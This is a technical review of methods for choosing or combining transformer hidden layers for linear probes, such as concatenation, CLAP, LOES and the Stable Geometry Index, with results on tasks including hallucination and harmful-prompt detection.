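Concatenation beats the better of the two single layers by 0.024 to 0.033 in every model, which is too much to be chance with a test set of this size. But the comparison includes no layer sweep, so we don't know how well the best single layer would do. In Lee and colleagues' study of false answers, the oracle layer scored 0.011 above the middle layer on average. If the difference is similar here, choosing a better layer would close about a third of the gap to concatenation.

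The L2 penalty allows a probe to work even with 150 times as many weights as training examples. Any part of the weights at right angles to all the training vectors increases the penalty without changing the fit, so the best weights are always a combination of the 900 training vectors. Fitting the probe therefore means choosing at most 900 numbers, plus the constant, however many layers we add.

*How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) also concatenates all layers, to predict how many tokens remain in a model's answer. The probe is a linear regression that reads every token of the answer. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, its average error for Llama-3.1-8B was 36.6 tokens, compared with 70.2 for always guessing the median. It also beat the probe on each individual layer, which is a stronger result than beating probes at two fixed depths.

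Concatenation typically fails through the fitting, when the layers aren't on a common scale or the penalty is too weak for so many coordinates.

### The learned layer mix

The learned layer mix goes back to ELMo, a 2018 language model that produced word vectors for use in other systems. It first adds up the hidden states of all layers, with one trained weight per layer, and then applies an ordinary probe to the sum. Batra, Gumber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations*, write it as

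$$\hat{y} = W\Big(\sum_{\ell}\alpha_\ell h^{(\ell)}\Big)$$

where $W$ is the probe and $\alpha_\ell$ the weight of layer $\ell$. For Llama-3.1-8B this takes 33 layer weights and 4,097 probe parameters, 4,130 in all.

The mix has so few parameters because it applies the same probe direction to every layer. That one direction can't fit every layer well when the direction that separates the classes changes with depth, as it did in Henry's measurements.

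Another limit follows from the way layers add to the hidden state. Write $u_i$ for what layer $i$ adds. Since $h^{(\ell)}$ contains every contribution up to layer $\ell$, the mix contains $u_i$ with a total weight of

$$\alpha_i + \alpha_{i+1} + \dots + \alpha_L$$

ELMo passes its layer weights through a softmax, so they are positive and sum to 1. The total weight on each layer's contribution can therefore only fall with depth, and the mix can't give layer 14's contribution more weight than layer 13's. Negative weights would make this possible. For example, $h^{(14)} - h^{(13)}$ leaves only layer 14's contribution.

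Batra and colleagues compared the learned mix with other methods on seven image-classification datasets, using a small version of the vision model DINOv2. Accuracy averaged 73.5% for the last layer, 75.0% for the learned mix, 75.4% for the last three layers concatenated, and 78.0% for three layers chosen by their own method, LOES. The mix did best on Fakeddit, a set of posts with text and images, with 89.7% against 87.9% for the last layer and at most 88.7% for LOES. On a regression task built from the fashion dataset FashionGen, however, the mix raised the error from 527 for the last layer to 637, and concatenating the last three layers raised it to 646. Adding layers can therefore make predictions worse, even though both methods could in principle have ignored all but the last layer.

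### Attention across layers

Attention can weight each layer differently depending on the text. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a method called CLAP to detect false answers.

1. Save the hidden state of the answer's last token at every layer.
2. Multiply each of these vectors by the same trained matrix, which shortens it from, say, 4,096 coordinates to 128.
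3. Put one extra trained vector in front of the shortened ones, and pass the sequence through one or two small transformer layers. Attention here runs across the layers of the language model instead of across tokens.
4. Feed the output at the position of the extra vector to a linear classifier.

For Llama-7B, CLAP has 862,000 parameters with one small transformer layer and 1.1 million with two. The paper also gives CLAP's size as 15,000 parameters for a two-billion-parameter model, but the shortening matrix alone needs far more.

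Suresh and colleagues tested CLAP on five models' own answers to two sets of factual questions and one set of reasoning questions. The middle columns of the table show AUROCs averaged over the three sets. The last two columns show CLAP's gain, in per cent, when it was trained on one dataset and tested on another. The "best layer" is the one that did best on validation data from the training dataset. The "vote" takes the majority decision of separate probes at every layer.

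| Model | Last layer, linear probe | CLAP | CLAP's gain over the best layer, new dataset | CLAP's gain over the vote, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.777 | 0.781 | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | 0.852 | 0.866 | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.884 | 0.885 | 1.3% | 5.2% |
| Gemma-2B | 0.702 | 0.727 | 3.6% | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.661 | 0.681 | −1.6% | 5.9% |

CLAP's average gain over the last layer is about 0.013. In Lee and colleagues' study, moving from the last layer to the oracle layer gained 0.034. The models and data differ, but a well-chosen single layer might match CLAP's gain. In the tests on new datasets, though, CLAP beat a layer chosen with labels in four of the five models.

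A simple vote among truthfulness probes, one per layer, did poorly. It was slightly better than the best single layer in two models, slightly worse in one and clearly worse in two. The vote counts every layer equally, including early layers that hold little of the signal. Averaging over all layers showed the same weakness on TruthfulQA.

Suresh and colleagues also tested whether attention improves on concatenation. They shortened each layer's vector to 128 coordinates, concatenated the results and trained a linear classifier. With Llama-7B, this probe had about half as many parameters as CLAP and reached an AUROC of 0.827 on TriviaQA and 0.870 on Natural Questions, compared with CLAP's 0.820 and 0.866. When they tested on questions about cities instead, CLAP was ahead by 0.007 and 0.017. They consider attention's benefit evident there, but the evidence that it beats concatenation is weak,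 because all the scores on these questions lie between 0.54 and 0.58 and the standard deviations over three runs are 0.009 to 0.026.

Ciernik, Morik and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, designed a similar method for image models. The conference version, *Attentive Multi-Layer Fusion for Vision Transformers*, calls it attentive layer fusion. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, which it treats as tokens, and adds a summary token. The method takes the summary token and the average of the patches at every layer, so a 12-layer model gives 24 vectors. It compares a trained query vector with each of the 24 and computes a weighted sum in which better matches count more. Several attention heads do this in parallel, and a linear classifier takes their combined output as input.

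The number of parameters depends on the length $d$ of the hidden states, not on the number of layers. The heads together have three matrices of size $d \times 2d$, and the output step has one of size $2d \times d$, for a total of about $8d^2$ parameters. That is 4.7 million for a vision model with $d = 768$. The same design would need 134 million for a language model with $d = 4{,}096$, far more than most probing datasets could support.

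Across 20 image datasets, attentive layer fusion improved accuracy by 5.54 percentage points on average over a linear probe on the last layer's summary token. Concatenating all layers also helped, but attention had the highest median gain. Ciernik and colleagues found linear probes on many layers unstable, and they attribute attention's advantage to its ability to adapt the weights. The gains were largest for images unlike the model's pretraining data, such as specialised images, for which the last layer may have lost useful detail. As with tool calls, the main baseline is a fixed layer, so the 5.54 points include any gain that could have come from choosing a better single layer.

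### Pooling over tokens, then over layers

The methods so far use one or two vectors per layer. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, start from all the tokens at all the layers. They reduce the tokens of each layer to one summary vector, then reduce the summaries to a single vector and apply a linear classifier to it. They tried three ways to do each reduction in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. This model gives 29 vectors per token, including the embedding, and each vector has 3,072 coordinates.

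Direct pooling takes the mean or the maximum of each coordinate and trains only the classifier, with about 3,000 parameters. The scoring gate trains one vector $v$ for each layer's tokens and one for the layers. It gives each input $x_i$ a score and turns the scores into weights that sum to 1:

$$s_i = \tanh(v\cdot x_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

This uses 30 × 3,072 weights plus the classifier, about 100,000 parameters in total. Multi-head attention replaces each of the 30 gates with a small attention block and uses 35 million.

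The table shows results for detecting harmful prompts and for sorting short texts by emotion. F1 combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that the probe flags. For the third column, Meyoyan and Del Corro trained the probes on WildGuardMix and tested them on ToxicChat.

| Method | ToxicChat (F1) | WildGuardMix (F1) | WildGuardMix to ToxicChat (F1) | Emotion (accuracy) |
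|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct pooling | 73.5 | 82.8 | 53.3 | 69.2 |
| Scoring gate | 80.5 | 86.0 | 64.8 | 84.6 |
| Multi-head attention | 84.5 | 88.6 | 72.9 | 87.7 |

On WildGuardMix, multi-head attention scores close to the 88.9 of WildGuard, a separate seven-billion-parameter model trained for this task. But the study includes no single-layer probe trained in the same way, so the gains could come from weighting the tokens, weighting the layers or having more parameters. A probe with the same token attention at one layer would separate these explanations.

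Meyoyan and Del Corro also look at how the scoring gate weights the layers. For toxic prompts, the weight is spread over layers 17 to 28, and they take this as a sign that the signal is distributed across depth. The gate's formula makes a spread like this hard to avoid. Because tanh keeps every score between −1 and 1, one input can weigh at most $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as much as another. With 29 layers, the largest possible weight for one layer is

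$$\frac{e}{e + 28/e} \approx 0.21$$

so the gate couldn't rely on a single layer even if only that layer held the signal. The limit matters more for tokens. In a prompt of 500 tokens, no token can get more than about 1.5% of the weight, so the gate can easily dilute evidence that sits in one word. Multi-head attention doesn't have this limit, which may be part of the reason it does better.

### Selecting complementary layers with LOES

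LOES (Layer-wise Optimal Embedding Selection) chooses three or four layers that should complement each other and concatenates them. Batra and colleagues call it a spectral method because one of its criteria uses the eigenvalues of each layer's covariance matrix, which measure how much the hidden states vary in different directions. The method also uses labels.

1. Take 20% of the labelled training data and save the hidden states at every layer.
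2. At each layer, fit a ridge regression, a linear regression with an L2 penalty, that predicts the class labels. Pick the layer with the best combination of low error and evenly spread variance.
3. Remove from every other layer whatever the selected layers can predict linearly, and fit a ridge regression from the remainder to the part of the labels not yet explained.
4. Pick the layer with the lowest score, add its predictions to the running total, and repeat step 3 until there are enough layers.
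5. Pass each selected layer through a small trained network that shortens it to 256 coordinates, concatenate the results and train a classifier on them.

The score in step 4 is

$$\text{Loss} + \alpha(1-\text{Iso}) + \gamma\,\text{Red} - \eta\,\text{Tri}$$

Loss is the error of the regression in step 3. Iso is the mean of the eigenvalues divided by their standard deviation. For example, Iso is 2 when the eigenvalues (the variances along each direction) are 1.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5, but 0.64 when they are 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Red measures how similar the layer is to those already selected, and Tri measures how far apart the class averages are. Only Loss and Tri require labels.

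The final probe keeps no parameters trained during selection. With four layers of 768 coordinates each, the shortening networks have about 790,000 parameters, and the classifier adds 1,024 weights per class.

In step 4, LOES refits the chosen layer to the original labels and adds its full prediction to the total, so the total can overshoot the target. Suppose two layers can each predict 0.8 of a target of 1. After the first, 0.2 remains. After the second, the total is 1.6 and the remainder is −0.6, so the third layer has to explain more than the second did. From then on, finding new information depends mostly on the removal in step 3 and on the similarity penalty.

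A result from ModernBERT, a 22-layer text model, helps separate the effect of choosing layers from the effect of combining them. The model was tested on MTOP, which involves sorting requests to a digital assistant by topic. Layers are counted from zero.

| Layers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Last layer | 81.4% |
| One LOES layer (3) | 92.5% |
| Two LOES layers (1, 21) | 95.5% |
| Three LOES layers (1, 3, 21) | 96.0% |
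| Ten LOES layers | 95.4% |

Combining three layers gains 14.6 points over the last layer, but 11.1 of those points come from reading layer 3 instead of the last layer. The other layers add 3.5 points. The gain over the best single layer may be smaller, since a full sweep could find a layer better than layer 3. Still, going from 92.5% to 96.0% removes almost half of the errors, so these layers seem to complement each other much more than LayerMix's do.

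Using several layers seems to matter more than which ones LOES selects. On MTOP, four random layers reached 93.9% and four LOES layers 94.5%, against 78.1% for the last layer alone. The four layers with the highest individual probe accuracies, a ranking much like LayerMix's, did equally well (94.6%), but finding them took 840 seconds, compared with five for LOES. Batra and colleagues also concatenated all 22 layers after shortening each one, and this probe scored 93.9% against 94.2% for LOES. They conclude that the selection criterion produces the gain, but the LOES figure for this task varies between 94.0% and 95.8% across the paper's tables, so the 0.3-point difference is weak support for this.

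LOES often chooses adjacent layers, even though it penalizes similarity between layers. In 10 of the paper's 17 example selections, the layers are consecutive. For example, it chose layers 0 to 3 of a speech model for detecting faked recordings. None of the four selections for text models is consecutive. The selections for ModernBERT usually combine very early layers with layers from the second half of the model, which a fixed band would have missed.

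LOES helps little when the last layer is already close to ideal. With DeiT, an image model trained to classify ImageNet pictures, it scored 0.19 and 0.25 points below the last layer on two datasets derived from ImageNet. LOES also selects layers one at a time, so it can miss the best set. Batra and colleagues trained a probe on each of the 220 sets of three layers in BERT-base and found that the best set beat LOES by 1.2 points on MTOP and 1.7 points on an emotion dataset. If they picked the best set by its test accuracy, as the table suggests, some of that difference is due to chance, because they took the highest of 220 scores.

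### Why the results conflict

By contrast, Lee and colleagues report that combining layers scored well below the oracle layer on false answers, with an AUROC of 0.870 for three spaced layers concatenated and 0.928 for CLAP.

| Study | Task | Combination | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Need for a tool, Qwen3-4B | All layers concatenated, 0.948 | Middle layer 0.916, last layer 0.893 |
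| Merzouk and colleagues | Remaining output length | All layers concatenated | Better than every single layer |
| Batra and colleagues | Topic of a request, ModernBERT | Three LOES layers, 96.0% | One LOES layer 92.5%, last layer 81.4% |
| Ciernik and colleagues | 20 image datasets | Attention over all layers | 5.54 points above the last layer |
| Suresh and colleagues | False answers, generated | CLAP | 0.013 above the last layer |
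| Lee and colleagues | False answers, supplied | Three layers concatenated 0.870, CLAP 0.928 | Oracle layer 0.952 |

**The baseline** explains part of the conflict. The largest gains are measured against the last layer, which is often a poor choice, while Lee and colleagues compare with the best layer they could find. The results for one and three LOES layers test this directly, but only in one model and on one task. There, about three quarters of the gain came from choosing a better layer. The baseline doesn't explain the whole conflict, because the output-length probe beat every single layer.

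Regularisation is the most likely reason for the concatenated probe's low score of 0.870. A concatenated probe can give a layer zero weights, so it should do at least as well as the best of its three layers if the fitting works. Yet 0.870 is below the average score of every single-layer rule that Lee and colleagues tried, including a random layer (0.918). Too weak a penalty would produce this kind of loss. When Sun and colleagues weakened the penalty on their own concatenated probe from $C = 0.0001$ to $C = 1$, the AUROC fell by 0.010 to 0.031. That drop is smaller than the loss in Lee and colleagues' study, so the penalty may not be the only problem. A simple check would be to refit the three-layer probe with several penalties.

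The penalty may also have exaggerated concatenation's lead in the tool-call study. Suppose all 33 vectors from Llama-3.1-8B were identical. A concatenated probe could give each copy the weights $w/33$ and produce the same scores as a single-layer probe with weights $w$, but its penalty would be

$$33 \times \frac{\lVert w\rVert^2}{33^2} = \frac{\lVert w\rVert^2}{33}$$

With the same $C$, the single-layer probe is therefore penalised 33 times as heavily. Sun and colleagues use $C = 0.0001$ as their default, which is close to the best value for the concatenated probe, and they report no separate tuning for single layers. When they made the concatenated probe's penalty ten times stronger, its AUROC fell by 0.002 to 0.022. The factor of 33 is only a rough guide because real layers aren't identical, but too strong a penalty could account for a good part of the single layers' deficit of about 0.03.

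**Sample size** should matter most for methods with many parameters. When Suresh and colleagues added up to ten sampled answers per question to the training data, CLAP's average lead over the last-layer linear probe on sampled answers rose from 0.009 to 0.016. The added answers were also more like the test answers, so their number may not be the only cause. Sun and colleagues retrained their concatenated probe on 90 of the 900 tasks and still got AUROCs between 0.813 and 0.894. They didn't repeat this with single layers, so we can't tell whether concatenation's advantage shrinks when labels are scarce.

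Lee and colleagues also tested CLAP in a less favorable set-up than the original. They ran it on supplied answers instead of generated ones, and they used fewer folds than for their other methods, which left less training data in each round. Their 0.928 result suggests that CLAP can underperform without tuning, but it doesn't refute the original results.

**The task** clearly affects how much combining layers helps, and the best evidence comes from studies that apply one method to many datasets. With the small DINOv2 model, LOES gained 12.3 points over the last layer at telling car models apart but only 0.6 points on Mini-ImageNet, a set of everyday images. Combining layers may also help on the tool-call data, which mix arithmetic, factual knowledge and tracing computer code, because a different layer could be best for each. Separate layer sweeps for the three kinds of task would show whether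 the best layer differs.

### What each method costs to run

How much computation a probe adds depends on whether the model would have run anyway. If we only want a label, the computation can stop at the deepest layer that the probe reads. In a 32-layer model, a probe at layer 14 needs 14 layers, or 44% of the model, and a band from layer 12 to layer 16 needs half the model. A probe that includes the last layer needs the whole model, even if that layer adds little to the score. LOES falls in between, since a selection such as layers 1, 3, 4 and 15 in ModernBERT lets the computation stop after 16 of the 22 layers.

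If the model will write an answer anyway, stopping early saves no time, and only the probe adds any. Linear probes add very little. Sun and colleagues measured less than 0.7 milliseconds for their concatenated probe, even in a 70-billion-parameter model, where the probe has 663,552 weights. The model typically takes 10 to 100 milliseconds to process a prompt.

Methods that use every token take more compute. Meyoyan and Del Corro timed their methods on 2,000 prompts and compared them with running a separate eight-billion-parameter safety model first.

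| Set-up | Time per prompt | Peak GPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| 3B model alone | 26.4 ms | 6.5 GB |
| With direct pooling | 29.7 ms | 6.5 GB |
| With the scoring gate | 30.9 ms | 6.7 GB |
| With multi-head attention | 40.3 ms | 7.0 GB |
| Separate 8B safety model, then the 3B model | 123.2 ms | 22.8 GB |

Multi-head attention adds 14 milliseconds, or 52%, to the time in this test, where the model wrote only one token per prompt. With a longer answer, those 14 milliseconds would be a much smaller share of the total.

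Storage depends more on the number of tokens than on the number of layers. CLAP and concatenation need only one vector per layer, as an ordinary layer sweep does. Pooling over tokens needs every token's vector at every layer, but a running system can pool each layer's tokens as soon as it computes them and keep only the summaries. Storage is therefore mainly a problem during training, when researchers often save all the hidden states to avoid rerunning the model.

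All the methods in the table below need labels to train the classifier.

| Method | How labels affect the layers | Trained parameters | Layers the model must run | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | Through the weights, trained jointly | One per coordinate per layer (135,168 for 33 vectors of 4,096) | Up to the deepest one included | Strong for output length. Promising for tool calls, but without a layer sweep. Poor for false answers in Lee and colleagues' study |
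| Learned layer mix | Through one trained weight per layer | About 4,100 | All | Small gains over the last layer on images, with one large failure in regression |
| CLAP | Through attention, separately for each text | About 1 million | All | Small gains over the last layer. Slightly behind concatenation on familiar data |
| Attentive layer fusion | Through attention, separately for each image | About 4.7 million for 768 coordinates | All | Large gains over the last layer on images |
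| Token-and-layer pooling | Through trained weights, except in direct pooling | 3,000 to 35 million | All | Good results on one model, without a comparable single-layer probe |
| LOES | Directly, in selecting the layers | About 0.8 million for four layers of 768 coordinates | Up to the deepest one selected | Large gains over the last layer. Close to four random layers on text |

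## Choosing layers when there are no labels

Nearly all the methods so far use labels to choose or weight the layers. Without labels, we can use a layer at a fixed depth, compare the geometry of the hidden states across layers, or combine all the layers instead of choosing. We still need labels to train the probe, so these methods help most when we have too few labels to rank the layers reliably, or when we have to choose a layer before collecting any.

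### Reading a fixed depth

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, scored every layer of several models, including Llama 3 and BERT, on 32 tasks from the MTEB collection. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average improvements ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. Comparing the best of many intermediate layers with a single last layer favors the intermediate ones, but luck is unlikely to explain a difference of 16%. The middle therefore looks like a better default than the end, though in a large model "the middle" can include ten layers.

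Odonnat and colleagues propose a more specific rule, which also fixes where inside the layer to read. They ran more than 144,000 probe evaluations, about 54,000 of them on nine language models and the rest on image models. In each layer they compared eight points: the first normalisation step, attention, the sum that adds attention's output to the hidden state, the second normalisation step, three points inside the MLP, and the block's output. They call these points modules. The gain of module $m$ at layer $\ell$ is its test accuracy minus that of the usual choice, the block's output at the last layer:

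$$g(\ell, m) = \text{acc}(\ell, m) - \text{acc}(\text{last}, \text{output})$$

They then define three oracle gains:

$$G_{\text{layer}} = \max_{\ell}\, g(\ell, \text{output}), \qquad G_{\text{module}} = \max_{m}\, g(\text{last}, m), \qquad G_{\text{joint}} = \max_{\ell, m}\, g(\ell, m)$$

The layer gain comes from picking the best depth while still reading the block's output. The module gain comes from picking the best point inside the last layer. The joint gain allows any combination of depth and point within the layer, so it can't be smaller than either of the other two.

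For language models, the rule is to read the second normalisation step at 60% depth. The table shows percentage accuracy averaged over 24 classification tasks.

| Model | Last layer, block output | 60% depth, block output | 60% depth, second normalisation | Best layer and module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.5 | 56.1 | 57.6 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.6 | 56.7 | 59.4 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6 | 58.3 | 61.1 | 61.6 |
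| Llama 3 1B | 56.6 | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.6 |
| Llama 3 3B | 58.9 | 59.7 | 61.1 | 61.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.9 | 61.3 | 62.3 | 62.8 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 59.1 | 59.3 | 61.1 | 61.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9 | 61.7 | 63.1 | 63.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5 | 62.6 | 64.2 | 64.3 |

The rule gains 2.4 points on average and recovers 86.0% of the joint gain. Reading the block's output at the best depth for each model recovers only 39.3%, even though this method uses the test scores to find that depth. The module seems to matter more than the depth here. Moving the block's output from the last layer to 60% depth adds about 0.5 points on average, and switching to the normalised vector at the same depth adds about 1.9 more.

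### Why the normalised vector does better

In these models, the second normalisation step takes the sum $x = h^{(\ell-1)} + a^{(\ell)}$, divides it by its typical size, and multiplies each coordinate by a weight fixed during the model's training:

$$\text{norm}(x)_j = g_j \times \frac{x_j}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} x_k^2}}$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates. This adds no information, but it can help a probe in two ways. First, Odonnat and colleagues average over tokens. If one token's vector has length 100 and another's has length 1, the first almost completely determines the average. Dividing by the size before averaging gives the two tokens a similar say. Second, the weights $g_j$ change the scale of the coordinates, which affects how strongly the L2 penalty holds back each one. The unnormalised sum after attention was also among the eight modules, and it lost to the normalised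 vector in the eight models where the latter was best, so normalisation itself probably helps.

The advantage may be smaller for other probes. Odonnat and colleagues standardised the vectors from image models but describe no such step for language models. Standardising every coordinate cancels out the weights $g_j$, and reading only the last token leaves no average for a long vector to dominate. With both changes, the only remaining difference between the normalised and unnormalised vectors is that normalisation divides each text's vector by its own size. Anyone who uses standardised last-token probes should therefore test the rule before relying on it.

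### What the 60% rule doesn't establish

Odonnat and colleagues used test scores to choose both the module and the depth, and they report the 86.0% on the same models and tasks. Luck probably inflates that figure only slightly, because each score averages 24 tasks. A bigger concern is whether the rule works on other models and tasks. The best depth was around 70% in the Qwen3 models and near 50% in Llama 3 and Gemma 3, so 60% is a compromise between families. A rule derived from Llama 3 and Gemma 3 alone would have picked too early a layer in Qwen3. Deriving the rule from two families and testing it on the third would be a fairer check.

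The 86.0% is also a share of the gain from using the single location that is best on average over the 24 tasks. Choosing the best location for each task would score at least as high, so the rule would recover at most 86.0% of that gain. The rule beat the last layer in 77.8% of the 216 combinations of model and task. Averaged over the models, it gained 10.9 points on one set of Polish reviews but lost 2.7 on Korean sarcasm detection and 2.2 on sorting tweets by topic. On Tswana news, it gained 9.6 points with Gemma 3 12B and lost 6.4 with Qwen3 1.7B.

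The probes in these tests classified ordinary texts, and each learned from only 8 to 16 examples per class. For false answers, Lee and colleagues found that layers 12 to 14 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 worked best, well before 60% depth. For image models, Odonnat and colleagues recommend a different location, the activation inside the last layer's MLP, but it recovers only 41.9% of the joint gain.

### How the best depth varies

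Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, studied how the best layer depends on the model, task and readout. The team, which includes three of the researchers behind LOES, trained linear and small neural-network probes on 25 models and 13 datasets. They recorded whether each of the resulting 617 layer curves peaked in the first, middle or last third of the model. One of the readouts uses the classification token, a special token that models such as BERT add to a text and whose vector can summarize the text.

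| Readout | Curves | Peak in first third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over tokens | 144 | 61.1% | 9.7% | 29.2% |
| Classification token | 244 | 11.1% | 22.1% | 66.8% |
| Last token | 150 | 33.3% | 28.0% | 38.7% |
| Sentence pair | 79 | 22.8% | 38.0% | 39.2% |

A plausible reason is that the early layers still represent individual words strongly, and averaging over tokens captures that information directly. The classification token receives it only through attention, which takes several layers.

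The table doesn't separate the effect of the readout from that of the task, because the researchers averaged over tokens only when classifying single texts. Within that task, by their counts, 33 of the 143 curves with other readouts (23%) peaked in the first third, compared with 61.1% of those with the mean. The readout therefore seems to affect where the curves peak, independently of the task.

The depth of the best layer also depends on the type of model. The median peak was at 17% depth in encoder-decoder models such as T5, 54% in decoder-only models such as GPT-2, 73% in encoders such as BERT, and 92% in encoders trained further to compare sentences. In the T5-style models, the median peak was at 8% depth when classification used an average over tokens, so a fixed 60% depth would have been far from the best layer. The best layer in that setting scored 29.5 points above the last on average.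 Odonnat and colleagues also averaged over tokens and found much later peaks, but they studied decoder-only models, which Batra and colleagues tested only on multiple-choice questions.

Some of these differences in location have little effect on the score. For encoders trained to fill in masked words, with the mean readout, the best layer was in the first third of the network in 53.6% of classification curves, but 87.5% of the curves had a layer there that scored within one point of the best. A layer chosen at a fixed depth can therefore score well without being the best one.

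Choosing the readout can matter more than choosing the layer. Batra and colleagues compared each readout at its own best layer and found that the mean scored 8.3 points higher than the classification token on classification. For sentence similarity, the classification token usually did better than the last token. We can only identify the best readout for a new task with labels, so a label-free rule for choosing the layer still leaves the readout undecided.

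### Effective rank

Since no single depth suits every case, Batra and colleagues try to find a good layer from the geometry of its hidden states. They put the vectors of many unlabelled texts into a matrix, one row per text, and compute its singular values $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$, which measure how far the vectors extend along a set of perpendicular directions. The effective rank summarises how evenly the vectors use these directions:

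$$\pi_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad e = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \pi_i \log \pi_i\Big)$$

With four equal singular values, every share $\pi_i$ is 0.25. The sum in the exponent is then log 4, and the effective rank is 4. With shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, it is

$$\exp(-0.7\log 0.7 - 3 \times 0.1\log 0.1) = \exp(0.250 + 0.691) \approx 2.56$$

The second set of vectors still spans four directions, but its spread is equivalent to about 2.56 equally used directions. Skean and colleagues use a related measure, matrix-based entropy, which is calculated from the squares of the singular values. Using the squares gives about 1.33 for the same example, so we can't compare effective ranks from different papers without checking the definitions.

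A high effective rank could help a linear probe. If the vectors hardly vary along the direction that separates the classes, the probe needs a large weight along that direction, which amplifies noise and is discouraged by the L2 penalty. But pure noise in many directions would also give a high effective rank, so a high rank doesn't show that any direction separates the classes.

### The Stable Geometry Index

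Batra and colleagues combine effective rank with other measures in the Stable Geometry Index (SGI), and read the layer with the highest total:

$$G_\ell = R_\ell + C_\ell + S_\ell + P_\ell$$

They first rescale each measure to run from 0 to 1 across the layers of one model, for one dataset and readout. $N(u)$ is the measure $u$ rescaled so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest 1, and $L(u)$ is the same rescaling applied to the logarithm of $1 + u - \min u$.

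**Residual.** The first term depends on how closely the singular values follow a power law, which would be a straight line on a plot of $\log \sigma_i$ against $\log i$. If $x$ is the share of variance that the best straight line explains,

$$R_\ell = \big(1 - N(x)_\ell\big)^2$$

The term is largest where the line fits worst, so the SGI formula favors a poor fit. Readers could easily conclude the opposite, because the paper's abstract refers to "power-law fit quality" and a table in its appendix describes the term as favoring a low error.

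**Capacity.** This term comes from the effective rank $e$:

$$Z_\ell = L(e)_\ell, \qquad C_\ell = Z_\ell(1 + Z_\ell)$$

It ranges from 0 to 2 and rises faster near the top.

The **stability** term combines two measures. The condition number $\kappa$ is the largest singular value divided by the smallest, and a high value means the vectors hardly vary in some directions. The local dimension $\delta$ estimates how many dimensions the vectors fill in a small neighbourhood, using each vector's distances to its two nearest neighbours.

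$$S_\ell = \big(1 - N(\kappa)_\ell\big) + \big(1 - \text{rank}(\kappa)_\ell\big) + L(\delta)_\ell$$

Here $\text{rank}(\kappa)$ is the layer's position when we sort the layers by condition number, also scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

**Depth.** With $d$ as the layer's number divided by the total number of layers,

$$P_\ell = N\big(d^4(1-d)\big)_\ell$$

The depth term peaks at $d = 4/5$, where its derivative $4d^3 - 5d^4$ is zero. Batra and colleagues chose this shape because earlier probing studies found the best layers in the later middle of the network. Those studies used labels, so SGI, like the 60% rule, relies on labelled results from older tasks. They call the depth term weak, but in a 12-layer model it adds 1 to the score of layer 10, 0.73 to that of layer 11 and 0 to that of layer 12.

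The table works through an invented model with four layers.

| Layer | Effective rank | Power-law fit | Condition number | Local dimension | R | C | S | P | SGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.98 | 500 | 8 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.21 | 0.04 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 60 | 0.95 | 200 | 12 | 0.14 | 1.56 | 2.70 | 0.40 | 4.80 |
| 3 | 100 | 0.90 | 300 | 14 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.57 | 1.00 | 6.57 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.96 | 2,000 | 10 | 0.06 | 1.17 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 1.92 |

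SGI picks layer 3. Because of the rescaling, the size of the differences between layers hardly matters. If the power-law fit ranged only from 0.979 to 0.980, the layers at the ends of that range would still get 1 and 0 for the residual term, even if the difference were noise.

The formula also does not depend on what the probe should predict, so for a given model, readout and set of texts, SGI picks the same layer whether we want to detect refusals or wrong answers. When these are easiest to detect at different depths, as in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, no rule based only on unlabelled hidden states can pick the best layer for both.

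### How close SGI gets to the oracle

Batra and colleagues ran their main test on 12 encoders and eight datasets, which gave 383 combinations of model, dataset, readout, probe type and data split. The table shows the average gain over the last layer and how often each rule picked one of the three best layers.

| Rule | Gain over last layer (points) | Picked a top-three layer |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle layer | 3.00 | 100% |
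| SGI | 1.20 | 51.7% |
| Highest effective rank | 0.45 | 42.8% |
| Last layer | 0.00 | 38.9% |
| Lowest condition number | −0.90 | 37.1% |
| Highest local dimension | −0.90 | 34.7% |

SGI recovers 40% of the oracle's gain. The 95% interval for SGI's gain is 0.85 to 1.54 points. This interval is probably too narrow, because the combinations share models and datasets, and SGI always picks the same layer for the linear probe and the neural-network probe on the same vectors.

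When the researchers removed only the capacity term, the gain fell to zero, and when they removed only the depth term, it fell to 0.73. The unlabelled geometry alone therefore recovers only about a quarter of the oracle's gain, and the rest of SGI's advantage depends on the preference for late-middle layers. The main comparison includes no fixed intermediate depth, such as always reading the layer at 80%, so we can't tell how much SGI improves on the simplest alternative. SGI has no fitted coefficients, but its full form was the best of 11 variants on the same 383 combinations that give the headline result of 1.20, so that figure may be slightly too high.

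The gain depends strongly on the type of model.

| Model type | Combinations | SGI's gain (points) | Oracle's gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder | 80 | 6.51 | 12.42 |
| State-space (one model) | 8 | 4.57 | 6.07 |
| Sentence encoder | 82 | 2.33 | 4.52 |
| Encoder | 383 | 1.20 | 3.00 |
| Decoder-only | 48 | 0.11 | 1.60 |

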